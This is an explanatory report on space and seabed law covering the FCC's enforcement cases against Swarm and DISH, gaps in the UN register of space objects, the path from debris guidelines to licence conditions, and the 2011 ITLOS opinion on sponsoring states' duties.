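### The company that launched without permission

Swarm Technologies, an American startup, wanted to operate about 100 tiny satellites to connect devices to the internet. The satellites, called SpaceBees, were a quarter of the size of a standard small satellite. Operators need to know where other satellites are to avoid collisions, and the FCC, quoted in Gizmodo, was concerned that SpaceBees were too small for the US military's tracking network to detect routinely.

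The FCC dismissed Swarm's application, but Swarm launched four satellites anyway in January 2018 on an Indian government rocket (*Space.com*, *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*). According to Fortune (2018), Swarm was the first company to launch satellites without authorization from any government regulator.

According to the FCC's order, Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency had discovered it. During the investigation, Swarm also disclosed that it had run unauthorized equipment tests on the ground and with weather balloons. In December 2018 it agreed to pay $900,000 ($225,000 per satellite), follow a five-year compliance plan and, for the next three years, file reports before its launches.

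In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O’Rielly*, the FCC commissioner supported the settlement but thought the fine was probably too small to deter anyone. He expected the bad publicity to be a stronger deterrent. Publicity may frighten a startup that needs investors, but the FCC had a stronger threat, which was to refuse the further licences Swarm needed to build its business. A long refusal would have cost Swarm far more than the fine. The FCC did not withhold permission for long, and by the time of the settlement it had authorized another Swarm launch, of three satellites.

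The case also shows a weakness in dividing permission between governments. India supplied the rocket, but only the American regulator, the FCC, had examined the satellites and objected to them. The FCC could refuse a licence but could not stop a launch in another country, and nobody on the Indian side stopped it either. Because an American company had arranged the launch, the United States was probably a launching state as well, and could have had to pay for damage caused by satellites that its own regulator had rejected. A rule requiring launch providers to see proof of the operator's licence before accepting a satellite would have kept the SpaceBees on the ground.

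### An $8,000 change of owner

In 2024 the FCC settled a much smaller case under the consent rule. It had investigated whether R2 Space, an American satellite company, failed to get the agency's approval before control of its satellite licence passed to another company, Meta Aerospace. R2 Space agreed to adopt a compliance plan and pay $8,000, less than a hundredth of what Swarm had paid.

A low penalty is reasonable if the new owner is competent and the only mistake was a missing form. But the penalty is tiny compared with the cost of running a satellite business, so it does very little to deter a company that wants to hide a sale.

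Moriba Jah, the debris researcher in the collection by Aoki and colleagues, thinks that governments do authorization quite well but fail at continuing supervision. One reason may be that an applicant wants a licence, so it brings the evidence to the agency. After launch the company has what it wanted, and the agency has to look for violations itself or rely on the company to report them. Agencies with few staff will mostly rely on the company's reports. That can work for a company that expects to need another licence soon, but it is a poor way to supervise one that is hiding something or has no further launches planned. The sale of a company is especially easy to miss, because its satellites can keep the same orbits and radio signals.

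## Does the United Nations register show which state answers for each satellite?

The United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space, which dates from 1962, is a useful record of what has gone into space but a poor guide to which state supervises each satellite. Roughly one satellite in ten is missing, and an entry does not show whether the state it names, or any other state, licensed the operator.

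### What states have to report

The UN General Assembly first asked states to report their launches in 1961. Reporting became compulsory for parties to the United Nations' *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space* (the Registration Convention), which opened for signature in 1975 and entered into force in 1976. A launching state that sends an object into orbit or beyond must enter it in a national register. It must then send the UN a short list of particulars "as soon as practicable":

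- the launching state or states
- a designator or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- the basic orbit, given as the time of one revolution, the angle to the equator, and the highest and lowest altitudes
- the object's general function

The state must also notify the UN when the object is no longer in orbit. It does not have to name the operator or the regulator, or report whether a licence exists.

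The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025) contains an American submission from September 2025 that lists hundreds of Starlink satellites with their names, launch dates and orbits. It describes each satellite's function only with the letter C. The table has no column for the operator, so readers must already know that Starlink belongs to SpaceX.

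### How states choose who registers

A satellite often has several launching states, but only one of them may register it. The convention requires them to choose that state jointly and provides no rule for resolving a disagreement.

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which maintains the register, asked governments how they decide which satellites to register. Forty-six states and the European Space Agency took part in the study, *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023). Many governments register a satellite if they, or a company under their jurisdiction, control it. One official said their country used to look for the state with its "hand on the joystick". The country later changed its law to look for the state with authority over whoever operates the satellite. If Tern Orbital, based in state A, steers its satellite from state F, the old rule could point to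 state F and the new one to state A. The new rule seems better, because state A can give Tern orders wherever its engineers work. State F could not register the satellite anyway unless it was also a launching state.

State B, where the launch took place, would normally want state A to register the satellite. Governments with launch sites told UNOOSA that they try to settle which state will register a satellite before it is launched, and some will not authorize the launch until this is settled. In extreme cases they have reluctantly registered a foreign customer's satellite themselves to avoid an "orphan satellite" that no state has registered.

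Some satellites have gone unregistered in this way. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who has audited the register since the 1990s, describes several disputes in *Complications*. By tradition, the owner's country registered a satellite. But the United Kingdom denied that it was the launching state or state of registry for Inmarsat's satellites, and the Netherlands refused responsibility for those of New Skies, a company based there. France had launched several of these satellites on Ariane rockets but left them out of its otherwise very thorough submissions. McDowell assigned the missing entries to the states that carried out the launches, reasoning that if they did not want the responsibility, they should have made sure another state took it. This is a sensible default, since a launch state can refuse to launch until another government agrees to register the satellite. The opposite mistake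 also happens, as when France and Germany both registered the two Symphonie satellites.

### What an entry settles

An entry in the register determines which state has jurisdiction and control over the satellite. Hobe compares this to the registration of ships and aircraft, which extends a state's law to ships and aircraft outside its territory. The launching states may still agree to divide jurisdiction and control differently, and the convention does not list such agreements among the details to be registered.

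Registration does not show that anyone supervises the operator. One government told UNOOSA that its registration office has no power to inspect satellites or verify what operators report. One state can also license a satellite that another state registers. The UK Space Agency's *UK Registry of Space Objects* (2021) explains that Britain keeps a supplementary register, partly to list satellites that it licensed but that another launching state registered. A government worried about one of these satellites could look it up in the UN register and complain to a state that never licensed the operator.

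An entry also does not reliably show which state would pay for damage. In its September 2025 submission, the United States noted that it is "not necessarily a launching State for each of the space objects it registers". This is hard to reconcile with the convention, which defines the state of registry as a launching state. The disclaimer probably helps the United States stop claimants from treating its entries as admissions of liability. A victim's government would therefore have to find out for itself who launched the satellite or procured the launch.

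### A satellite sold in orbit

Suppose state A registers Tern's imaging satellite, and three years later Tern sells it to an operator in state E. The buyer moves the controls to state E and gets a licence there. If the governments do nothing more, the UN register still lists state A, which keeps legal jurisdiction and control over the satellite but can no longer give orders to the people steering it. State E can, but it is not in the register. States A and B remain liable as launching states.

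State E cannot simply take over the entry, because it had no part in the launch. Several governments told UNOOSA that they would refuse to register a satellite in this position. Others remove a satellite from their own register once a company has sold it abroad. If state A removes the satellite and state E refuses to register it, the satellite will be on neither state's register.

One government tries to prevent this by requiring the foreign buyer to promise in a letter that its state will register the satellite and that the UN will be notified. But a company cannot commit its government to anything. State A would be safer keeping its entry until it heard from state E's government directly.

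States have sometimes ignored the difficulty. When Sweden bought the British satellite Marcopolo 1, the registration moved to Sweden in 1999, according to *Complications*. If the purchase was Sweden's only connection with the satellite, Sweden was not a launching state and so did not meet the convention's definition of a state of registry. The change still made the register more useful than following the convention accurately would have, because the satellite was then listed under the country that owned it.

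*Change of Ownership, Change of Registry* (Hörl and Hermida, 2003) listed transfers to non-launching states among the convention's known weaknesses. Twenty years later, one government told UNOOSA that the sale of a satellite in orbit had surprised it. The companies had not informed the state of registry, and the governments were still discussing what to do.

### How complete is the register?

The best-documented independent audit, *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani, checked every payload launched up to the end of 2016 against the registrations that states had made by December 2017. UNOOSA has published its own counts in the 2023 study, in a presentation of its *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025), and on its web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*.

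| Count | Launched | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell and colleagues, launches to the end of 2016 | 7,575 | 7,106 | 93.8% |
| UNOOSA, November 2023 | almost 17,000 | 15,550 | about 91% |
| UNOOSA, September 2025 | about 21,750 | about 19,928 | about 91.5% |
| UNOOSA, web page with updates to February 2026 | not given | not given | about 85% |

A drop from 91.5% to 85% in about five months would be unusually large. Launches have been growing faster than registrations, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference, so the two figures may have been calculated differently. UNOOSA's Online Index, which is used to look up individual satellites and find unregistered ones, would help settle this, but the same web page carried a notice that the index was unavailable.

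*Representing and querying space object registration data using graph databases*, a newer independent analysis, is less favourable than most of these counts, finding that compliance has declined over time and has fluctuated between 70% and 90% in the past decade.

Most of the gaps in the older record look like carelessness. A category table for McDowell's 2017 audit, *Unregistered Satellites*, lists only 20 of the 469 missing payloads as probable deliberate omissions, among them Soviet weapons tests from 1966. Another 87 were objects that states considered outside the rules, such as instrument packages they did not count as full payloads. In an earlier analysis, McDowell attributed most failures to administrative oversight or confusion about which state should register. Eleven Soviet satellites from July to September 1970 are missing, probably because a single document got lost. The United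 States, China, Israel and Saudi Arabia had the most unregistered satellites from before 2014. Canada and France registered all of their missing satellites after McDowell published the first edition of his audit, so public lists may prompt states to fill the gaps.

Governments gave UNOOSA similar explanations for missing registrations in 2023. Some had expected another state to register the satellite, or were still waiting for the operator's data. Others had not registered student satellites, or satellites that had already fallen back to Earth. Some governments also regard military satellites as "deniable", although the convention does not exempt them. Sawmiller (2024), in *Using machine learning to predict state compliance with international legal obligations*, built a model that predicted with 90% accuracy whether a state would register an object. Objects that came down within five years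 of launch were less likely to appear in the register. A state may see little point in registering a short-lived satellite, even though it can still hit another one while in orbit.

### Late and outdated entries

Governments interpret "as soon as practicable" to mean anything from days to years. Among countries with more than 100 registered satellites, the median delay ranges from 83 to 342 days, according to *Representing and querying space object registration data using graph databases*. Recent US launches fall within that range. United Nations records show that objects launched in January 2025 entered the register on 10 June, and those launched in May and June entered it on 3 October. The UN issued the document with the May and June data only on 23 December. If a satellite collided with something a month after launch, the victim's government could therefore easily find no entry for it.

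The orbital data soon go out of date. The American submission gives orbits as they stood at the end of May for satellites launched that month. Most of the Starlink satellites launched on 2 May were then about 480 kilometres up, but one was still near 408 kilometres, and it had probably moved by the time anyone read the document. Some older American entries had no orbital data, or data that *Complications* describes as manifestly spurious. A register like this can help identify a satellite, but operators need much fresher data to avoid collisions.

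States are worse at reporting the end of a satellite's life. Fewer than a third of the convention's parties in the UNOOSA study notify the UN when an object has left orbit, or plan to. A few had nothing to report because none of their satellites had come down yet. The study relied on governments that chose to take part, and neither Russia nor China did, so its figures may well make states' general practice look better than it is.

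### Did the 2007 recommendations help?

The General Assembly tried to improve registration in December 2007 with resolution 62/101. According to an ITU summary, it recommended that states report in a uniform way and include changes in a satellite's status, its re-entry, and any move to a disposal orbit. It also recommended that companies that sell launches tell their customers to contact the appropriate governments about registration. States should also report changes of supervision under the resolution, which would cover Tern's sale to the operator in state E. UNOOSA's model form has a section for these changes.

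The recommendations have made reports more uniform. More than two-thirds of the registering participants in the UNOOSA study used the model form, and 55 states had given UNOOSA a contact for registration questions. Nearly two-thirds of registering participants named the owner or operator in their latest submission, although the convention does not require it.

There is little evidence that the resolution persuaded more states to register satellites. The share of satellites registered has not risen since the 2017 audit, and the resolution is not binding. The share might have fallen further without it, but states' poor record on re-entry notices suggests that a recommendation adds little where governments already neglect a binding duty.

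### Thousands of satellites from one company

On 1 October 2025, 8,366 of the world's 13,026 active satellites belonged to Starlink, according to figures in Trade & Industry Development. The United States has been registering Starlink satellites in long lists every few months, which keeps the overall share of registered satellites fairly high. That share therefore depends heavily on one government's filings for one company, and it can be high even if smaller operators' satellites are often missing from the register.

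The main effect so far is probably a larger registration backlog. Ex Terra's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026) cites industry figures showing that 4,434 satellites were launched in 2025, 65% more than in 2024. States registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, according to a summary on Gondola of UNOOSA's annual report. That is 59% of the number launched that year, but close to the roughly 2,700 launched in 2024, so much of the shortfall may be due to delay, and later submissions should fill part of it.

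Licensing and registration also differ more for constellations. Governments told UNOOSA that they may license satellites in batches, but the convention requires a separate register entry for each one. One government based its registration numbers on its licences and so gave two satellites the same number. Under the proposed EU Space Act, Tern could get a single authorization for 40 identical satellites, but its state of registry would still have to give the UN details of each one.

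## How did voluntary space debris guidelines become licence conditions?

No space treaty sets a deadline for removing a dead satellite from orbit. The deadlines that companies face today began as advice from space agencies, and national regulators later made them licence conditions. A company breaks no law by ignoring a guideline, but the regulator can fine it if its licence contains the same deadline.

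Space debris consists of dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments of both. Fragments smaller than 10 centimetres can disable a working satellite. In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler warned that fragments from collisions could cause more collisions, in a chain reaction that would make spaceflight too dangerous. An operator saves money by leaving a dead satellite where it is, while everyone else in that orbit shares the risk, so goodwill alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

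### From NASA's advice to the UN's

In the 1990s NASA proposed that operators remove their satellites from low Earth orbit, the region below 2,000 km, within 25 years of the end of the mission. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere eventually brings satellites down, much sooner at lower altitudes. An operator can therefore comply by flying low from the start, or by saving fuel to lower the orbit at the end. According to the FCC's 2022 order on satellite disposal, *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age*, NASA chose 25 years as a compromise between limiting debris and the cost of that fuel.

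NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Russian and Japanese agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993. Nine more agencies have joined since, including those of China and India. The committee published its guidelines in 2002. In its annual report on the space environment, ESA (2026) traces most debris measures to four aims: releasing less debris in normal operations, preventing break-ups, clearing busy orbits after a mission, and avoiding collisions.

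The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted a shorter set of guidelines in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed them that December. They call for limits on how long spent satellites and rocket stages stay in low orbit but leave out the 25-year figure, so a regulator that wanted a number still had to use the agencies' version. In 2019 the committee added guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, which also cover national regulation, data sharing and help for countries new to space. Neither UN text is binding, but the UN's backing gave the engineers' advice political weight.

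### How a licence turns advice into law

The comprehensive debris rules that the FCC adopted in 2004 mainly required disclosure. Applicants had to state that they had assessed and limited the risk of explosions and collisions. They also had to describe how they would dispose of the satellite and how much fuel, if any, they would set aside for this. The FCC consistently applied the 25-year limit when deciding whether to license satellites outside geostationary orbit, although the limit was not in the rules.

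Suppose Tern Orbital, the invented company from state A, plans a satellite with no engine that would stay in orbit for 12 years after its mission. The satellite meets the agencies' guideline, but if state A's regulator has adopted a five-year limit, Tern must choose a lower orbit or add an engine to get its licence. Once the regulator approves Tern's disposal plan and attaches it to the licence, the plan binds Tern under state A's law. The guideline remains voluntary, and state A could have chosen a different limit or none.

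France wrote the 25-year limit into binding technical regulations in 2011, under its Space Operations Act. Britain left more to the regulator. Its Outer Space Act allows a licence to govern how the operator disposes of a satellite, and the regulator can assess each applicant's plan against the international guidelines. The British approach is easier to adapt to an unusual mission, but its requirements are harder to predict than France's published limit.

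The legal basis for the American limit is the Communications Act, a statute about radio. When members of the House of Representatives asked about the FCC's debris rules, its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel (2022), cited the Act's provisions on licensing radio stations and encouraging the use of radio in the public interest. The FCC reasons that debris threatens future satellites and the services they provide.

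### The DISH penalty

In October 2023, the FCC issued its first penalty for breaking a debris commitment. It punished DISH, an American television broadcaster, over EchoStar-7, a satellite the company had launched in 2002.

EchoStar-7 was in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation and seem to hang over one spot. There is no air at that height to bring a dead satellite down, so operators are supposed to raise it into a "graveyard" orbit. The agencies' guidelines include a formula for how far. For a nearly circular orbit, the minimum distance above geostationary altitude, in kilometres, is

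ΔH = 235 + 1000 × C × A/m

where A/m is the satellite's cross-section in square metres divided by its mass in kilograms without fuel, and C measures how strongly sunlight pushes on it. A large, light satellite needs a wider margin because sunlight disturbs its orbit more. With C at 1.5 and 0.04 square metres per kilogram, for example, the result is 295 km.

DISH had promised to raise the satellite 300 km above the geostationary arc in a disposal plan that the FCC approved in 2012. According to the FCC's penalty announcement (2023), DISH expected to retire the satellite in May 2022 but found in February that very little fuel was left. It raised the satellite only about 122 km above the arc. ESA defines the protected region as extending 200 km above geostationary altitude, so the satellite was still inside it.

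DISH admitted liability, paid $150,000 and agreed to a compliance plan. It had violated the Communications Act, the FCC's rules and its own licence. The FCC did not have to show that a guideline was binding or that EchoStar-7 had hit anything, because DISH's licence included its promise to raise the satellite by 300 km. *Echostar-7* (Masson-Zwaan and Johnson, 2024) calls the penalty the first fine for failing to follow debris mitigation procedures. American officials later included the case in a presentation to the UN space committee's legal subcommittee, and UNOOSA published it.

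DISH's $150,000 fine was a sixth of what Swarm had paid for launching without permission. A broadcaster might well earn more than that by keeping a satellite in service a little longer and using up the fuel it needs for disposal. There is no sign that DISH did this deliberately, but a fine of that size would hardly stop a company that wanted to. The case ended in what The Space Review's *The FCC's authority in regulating orbital debris* describes as a negotiated decree, so no court ruled on how far the FCC's authority over debris extends.

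### Why the FCC cut 25 years to five

On 29 September 2022 the FCC replaced its 25-year benchmark with a binding five-year rule. The rule covers satellites that end their missions in or passing through low Earth orbit and rely on re-entry into the atmosphere for disposal. They must re-enter as soon as practicable, and within five years. The five years start when a satellite can no longer manoeuvre to avoid collisions or, if it never could, when it completes its main mission.

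The best evidence against the change came from NASA, whose debris office had calculated that a five-year limit would reduce debris by only 10% over 200 years compared with the 25-year limit. The office called this "not a statistically significant benefit", and several satellite companies cited the study to defend the older limit. Darren McKnight, of the satellite-tracking company LeoLabs, replied that the study ignored debris created below about 800 km because it falls back to Earth within decades. That debris has little effect on a 200-year forecast, but working satellites have to dodge it until it falls. McKnight estimated that a typical dead satellite would circle the Earth 135,000 times in 25 years and pass through the orbits of 800 active spacecraft.

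The FCC found this argument persuasive, and reasonably so, because the NASA study measured long-term growth in debris and the new rule was also meant to protect satellites operating now. Most companies and experts who commented supported the five-year limit, including SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites already flew low. A strict limit costs such a company much less than it costs companies with satellites in higher orbits.

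The rule also applies to foreign satellites whose operators want access to the American market. If Tern wanted American customers, it would have to meet the five-year limit even if state A still allowed 25 years. But the FCC exempted satellites already in orbit and did not require new launches to comply until 29 September 2024. Some of the related reporting requirements needed White House approval, which they received only in July 2024, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

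The FCC refused to include an exception for satellites that fail. A company whose satellite breaks down must ask for a waiver, which the FCC said it would not grant liberally. It promised to treat scientific missions as a special category for waivers, partly because NASA worried about small research satellites without engines. It also considered a one-year limit for large constellations but postponed a decision.

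### The 2026 rewrite

In July 2026 the FCC adopted a new satellite rulebook, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), which keeps the five-year limit but changes what applicants promise. The proposed text would have required applicants to certify that their satellites will come down within five years. Amazon and the satellite operator Telesat objected that nobody can guarantee this. Applicants will now certify that their satellites "will be designed and operated" to come down in time. This moves the promise from an obligation of result towards an obligation of conduct. The FCC describes the new disposal rules as largely similar to the old ones, so a company whose satellite fails may still need a waiver.

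A change in procedure probably matters more. Applicants must still file a debris plan and keep it up to date, but the FCC no longer has to review or approve it before granting a licence. The agency will rely on public scrutiny of the plans, statements made under penalty of perjury, and later enforcement. This should make licensing faster, but it also makes the system depend more on continuing supervision, which is the part governments do worst, if Moriba Jah is right.

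A company can also get a conditional licence and file its final debris plan later. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that such a company may not launch until the FCC has approved the plan. However, the FCC says it treats these plans consistently with all others, so its approval may involve little scrutiny.

NASA had asked the FCC to go further and have satellites in large constellations use their engines to descend, and stay able to avoid collisions until they reached a very low altitude, such as 250 km. The FCC declined, partly because neither agency had defined "large constellation", and opened a further consultation on debris.

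The five-year rule does not cover rocket stages. The FAA had proposed a 25-year limit for upper stages but withdrew it in early 2026, according to SpaceNexus' *Space Debris Regulations*, an industry guide. The agency can still attach debris conditions to individual launch licences. In 2023, ESA adopted a standard that binds only its own projects. It sets a five-year limit and requires the chance of a collision with anything larger than a centimetre, from the end of the mission until re-entry, to be below one in 1,000.

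### How many satellites comply?

ESA works out compliance from tracking data instead of asking operators. It treats a satellite's mission as over once a full calendar year has passed without a manoeuvre, or earlier if the operator steers it into the atmosphere. For satellites that never manoeuvre, it estimates the end of the mission from similar ones that do. It then predicts how long the satellite will remain in low orbit. A satellite counted as compliant may therefore still be in orbit, and the figures do not show whether its operator drained the fuel and batteries that could make it explode.

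The table shows results for satellites that have finished their missions since 2020, calculated from ESA's breakdown by mass. The middle column gives the share whose working orbit was already low enough to meet the 25-year limit without any action at the end of the mission.

| Mass of satellite | Clears low orbit within 25 years | Working orbit already met the 25-year limit | Clears low orbit within 5 years |
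|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 87% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 91% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | about 41% | about 40% |

Among satellites under 1,000 kg, almost all compliance with the 25-year limit comes from satellites that flew in orbits that decay within that time, and very little from operators moving them out of longer-lived orbits. The heaviest satellites comply much less often, which is worrying because they can produce the most fragments.

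Operators choose low orbits in large part for business reasons that would apply even without debris rules. Falling launch costs made it possible to put up thousands of satellites, as Sandler (2025) points out in *Governing Outer Space*, and cheap launches also make it affordable to replace satellites that come down quickly. Small satellites often share a rocket and have to accept the orbit it offers.

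Regulation may also have influenced the choice of orbit. McKnight told the FCC that the 25-year limit encouraged companies to fly below 650 km, where satellites would comply without any action by the operator. The debris-removal company Astroscale complained that this had made those orbits more crowded. Some of the compliance that looks natural could therefore be a response to licensing, but ESA's figures do not show how much.

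Satellites that would otherwise stay up too long are a better test of operators' behaviour. Over the past decade, the share that operators moved into a compliant orbit ranged from 5% to 85%, with a rising trend. ESA links part of the improvement to large constellations retiring their satellites. In the 100 to 1,000 kg class, which constellations dominate, operators took action to bring down 51% of satellites even though their orbits already met the 25-year limit. The guideline cannot explain these efforts, but constellation owners have their own reasons to clear dead satellites out of the way of working ones, and the FCC also sets conditions for large constellations case by case.

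It is too early to judge the five-year rule. The rule covers satellites launched after September 2024, and ESA's satellite figures stop at the end of that year, when few of those satellites could have finished their missions. ESA also deliberately leaves out who owns each object, so its report cannot show whether operators in countries with binding limits do better.

The share of rocket stages that operators steered back into the atmosphere after launch rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade, even though the FAA had no general deadline for disposal. Licence conditions in other countries and demands from government customers may have contributed, but the increase evidently did not require a binding deadline in the largest launch market.

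Despite these improvements, ESA considers present compliance too low. If current trends continue, its index of collision and debris risk will reach four times ESA's first target for sustainability. ESA thinks the usual goal of 90% successful disposal will have to rise to nearly 100%.

### Why regulators did this and not a treaty

A treaty could bind every spacefaring state to one disposal limit, but governments have not agreed on a widely accepted new space treaty since the 1970s. Sandler attributes the deadlock to the need for consensus among more than 110 parties. Some want freedom to mine, some want a share of the proceeds, and others give priority to arms control. They broadly agree on some issues, such as removing debris, but a new treaty would require agreement on much more.

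Licensing avoids that bargain because one regulator can adopt a limit, specify when the period starts and decide what to do about research satellites without persuading Russia or China. Engineers can settle the technical details, and a country with a large market can extend the limit to foreign companies. The American change was not especially quick, though a treaty would probably have taken much longer. The FCC first asked in 2018 whether to shorten the 25-year limit, and the new limit did not apply to launches until late 2024.

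The weakness is that each government decides how much of the advice to adopt. Officials from several space agencies told Sandler that they use a "cost-benefit" assessment to decide how far to follow the UN's 2019 guidelines. The rules can differ even within one country. The FCC's five-year rule covers commercial and other non-federal satellites, while the US government's own standard practices, last revised in 2019, allow up to 25 years.

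A licence condition is also easy to change. The FCC proposed its new rulebook in October 2025 and adopted it nine months later. The agency kept the five-year limit, but could have dropped it by the same procedure, and no other government would have had a treaty right to object. Sandler proposes regular conferences at which the parties to the Outer Space Treaty would agree on what its vague terms mean. That would avoid amending the treaty, though states may find it just as hard to agree on an interpretation as on an amendment.

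The guidelines may still have some legal effect between states, because liability for a collision in orbit depends on fault. Sandler thinks fault is practically impossible to prove without an agreed standard of care. If most major regulators required disposal within five years, a government whose satellite was hit could argue that a careful operator would have removed the other satellite in time. The launching state could answer that it had never agreed to that limit.

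## What did the 2011 seabed opinion say sponsoring states owe?

A state that sponsors a seabed mining company must do its utmost, through laws that it enforces, to make the company follow the rules. If it has done this, it does not have to pay for damage the company causes, even when the company cannot pay. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, the branch of ITLOS that interprets the mining rules in UNCLOS, reached these conclusions unanimously in its advisory opinion of 1 February 2011. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but this one is probably still the fullest judicial account of what a state owes for a company it has authorized.

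### Nauru's worry

A company that applies to explore the Area usually proposes two sites of similar value. The Authority gives it one and reserves the other for itself or for developing states. In April 2008 two companies applied for reserved sites. Nauru sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (Freestone 2011) puts Nauru's population at under 10,000 and its GDP at $34 million.

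The companies asked the Authority in 2009 to postpone their applications, and in March 2010 Nauru proposed that the Authority seek legal advice. Nauru had sponsored NORI on the assumption that it could limit its potential costs. A country that allows a mine on its own land generally risks only what it has, such as its environment. Nauru feared that a sponsor liable for damage in the Area could lose more than it owned. Poor states would then be unable to sponsor anyone, although one of the aims of UNCLOS is to help them take part in mining.

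The Authority's Council did not adopt Nauru's detailed questions. In May 2010 it sent the Chamber three more abstract ones:

1. What are the legal obligations of a sponsoring state?
2. How far is the state liable if the company it sponsors breaks the rules?
3. What measures must the state take to fulfil its responsibility?

This was the Chamber's first case and the first request to any part of the Tribunal for an advisory opinion. Twelve states filed written statements, and the Chamber answered within nine months.

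### Why a company needs a sponsor

In paragraphs 74 to 79 the Chamber explained why UNCLOS requires sponsorship even when a company already has a nationality and owners. Neither nationality nor ownership is enough to make the company follow the treaty, so the state must also decide to sponsor it. Corrin Minerals, the invented company that needs sponsorship from states C and D, must keep both sponsorships while it holds its contract. Each government gives the Authority a certificate assuming responsibility under UNCLOS.

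A sponsoring state has therefore knowingly accepted its duties, whereas a government may be responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty for a space company it has never examined.

The Chamber also thought that a sponsor's supervision serves all states, not only the sponsor, because the minerals belong to humankind and all states have an interest in how they are mined. Later in the opinion, the Chamber draws on this idea when it refuses to treat sponsorship as a private deal between a government and a company.

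### What "responsibility to ensure" means

In paragraphs 107 to 116, the Chamber held that the sponsor's "responsibility to ensure" compliance is a duty of due diligence and not a guarantee. The state must "exercise best possible efforts" and "do the utmost". The Chamber found support in the French and Spanish texts, whose verbs (*veiller à* and *velar*) suggest watching over something. It also considered the alternative unsatisfactory, which was to rely only on the ordinary rule that a company's conduct is not the state's own. That would have left sponsors responsible for very little.

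The opinion does little to settle the dispute over Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Bin Cheng's strict reading depends on the words "national activities", which the seabed provisions do not contain. In paragraph 182 the Chamber stated that the seabed rules do not attribute a contractor's acts to its sponsor, so the two regimes may well differ on attribution.

In paragraph 117 the Chamber said that riskier activities require a higher standard of diligence. It considered commercial exploitation riskier than exploration, and exploration generally riskier than prospecting. The standard may also vary by mineral, so polymetallic sulphides, for example, may need different precautions from nodules.

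The standard can also rise as scientists learn more, so a state has to keep its laws under review. Suppose state C passed a sensible law when Corrin was only taking samples. That law may no longer be adequate if Corrin starts commercial mining, or if researchers discover that its collector does more harm than expected. The drawback is that no government can know in advance how many inspections will satisfy the Chamber.

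### Six direct obligations

Sponsoring states also have direct obligations, which they must fulfil themselves, separate from their duty to ensure that the contractor follows the rules. In paragraph 122, the Chamber named six as among the most important. Its formal answer at the end of the opinion lists five and deals with environmental impact assessment separately.

| Direct obligation | Main source | What it means for state C |
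|---|---|---|
| Assist the Authority | UNCLOS, Article 153 | Use national law to help the Authority control Corrin |
| Apply a precautionary approach | The Authority's exploration regulations | Act on plausible signs of harm without waiting for scientific certainty |
| Apply best environmental practices | The Authority's 2010 regulations on sulphides | Hold Corrin to current good practice |
| Secure guarantees for emergencies | The Authority's exploration regulations | If Corrin has not shown that it can carry out an emergency order, make it provide a guarantee or arrange help for the Authority |
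| Make compensation available | UNCLOS, Article 235 | Give pollution victims a way to claim against Corrin under state C's law |
| Have environmental impacts assessed | UNCLOS, Article 206, and customary law | See that Corrin assesses its impacts, and cooperate with the Authority in monitoring them |

To monitor mining's impact, the contractor, its sponsor and the Authority set up one zone that mining affects and another that they leave undisturbed, and compare conditions in the two.

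The Chamber was fairly bold in reading a requirement of best environmental practices into the 2000 nodule regulations, which mention only the "best technology" available to the contractor. It reasoned that the Authority's members had become convinced that a higher standard was needed by the time they adopted the sulphide regulations, and that the older rules should be interpreted accordingly. This approach allows old rules to be brought into line with newer ones without an amendment, though a government that relied on the exact wording of the 2000 rules could reasonably have been surprised.

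A state that has good mining laws is exempt from liability for its contractor's breaches, but not for its own failure to fulfil a direct obligation. If state C supervised Corrin perfectly but gave pollution victims no way to claim compensation, its supervision would not be a defence to a complaint about the missing remedy. For some of the other direct obligations, the distinction from due diligence may make little practical difference. The Chamber said, for example, that a sponsor fulfils its duty to assist the Authority by exercising due diligence over the contractor.

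### Precaution as part of due diligence

The precautionary approach comes from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures to prevent it. The Authority's exploration regulations made this principle a binding duty.

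In paragraph 131, the Chamber held that precaution is part of due diligence even where the regulations do not apply, and that a sponsoring state is not diligent if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". It also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Freestone considers this perhaps the most significant part of the opinion's discussion of due diligence.

Suppose a study suggests that the sediment Corrin stirs up might smother animals far outside its site, but scientists disagree about how far the sediment travels. State C cannot wait for proof of the damage before acting, but it does not have to ban the work immediately, because Principle 15 refers to cost-effective measures. It could order more monitoring or limit Corrin's tests to a smaller area.

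### Should poor sponsors owe less?

Nauru's request raised the question of whether a small, poor state should owe as much as a rich one. The Chamber held in paragraph 158 that the general duties and liability rules apply equally to all sponsoring states. UNCLOS favours developing states in several ways, such as by reserving sites for them, but only through specific provisions. Its provisions on sponsors' responsibility contain no such preference.

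The Chamber also reasoned that if poor states owed less, companies in rich countries could set up subsidiaries in those states to get lighter regulation. It feared that sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread, like the countries with lax rules where some shipowners register their vessels.

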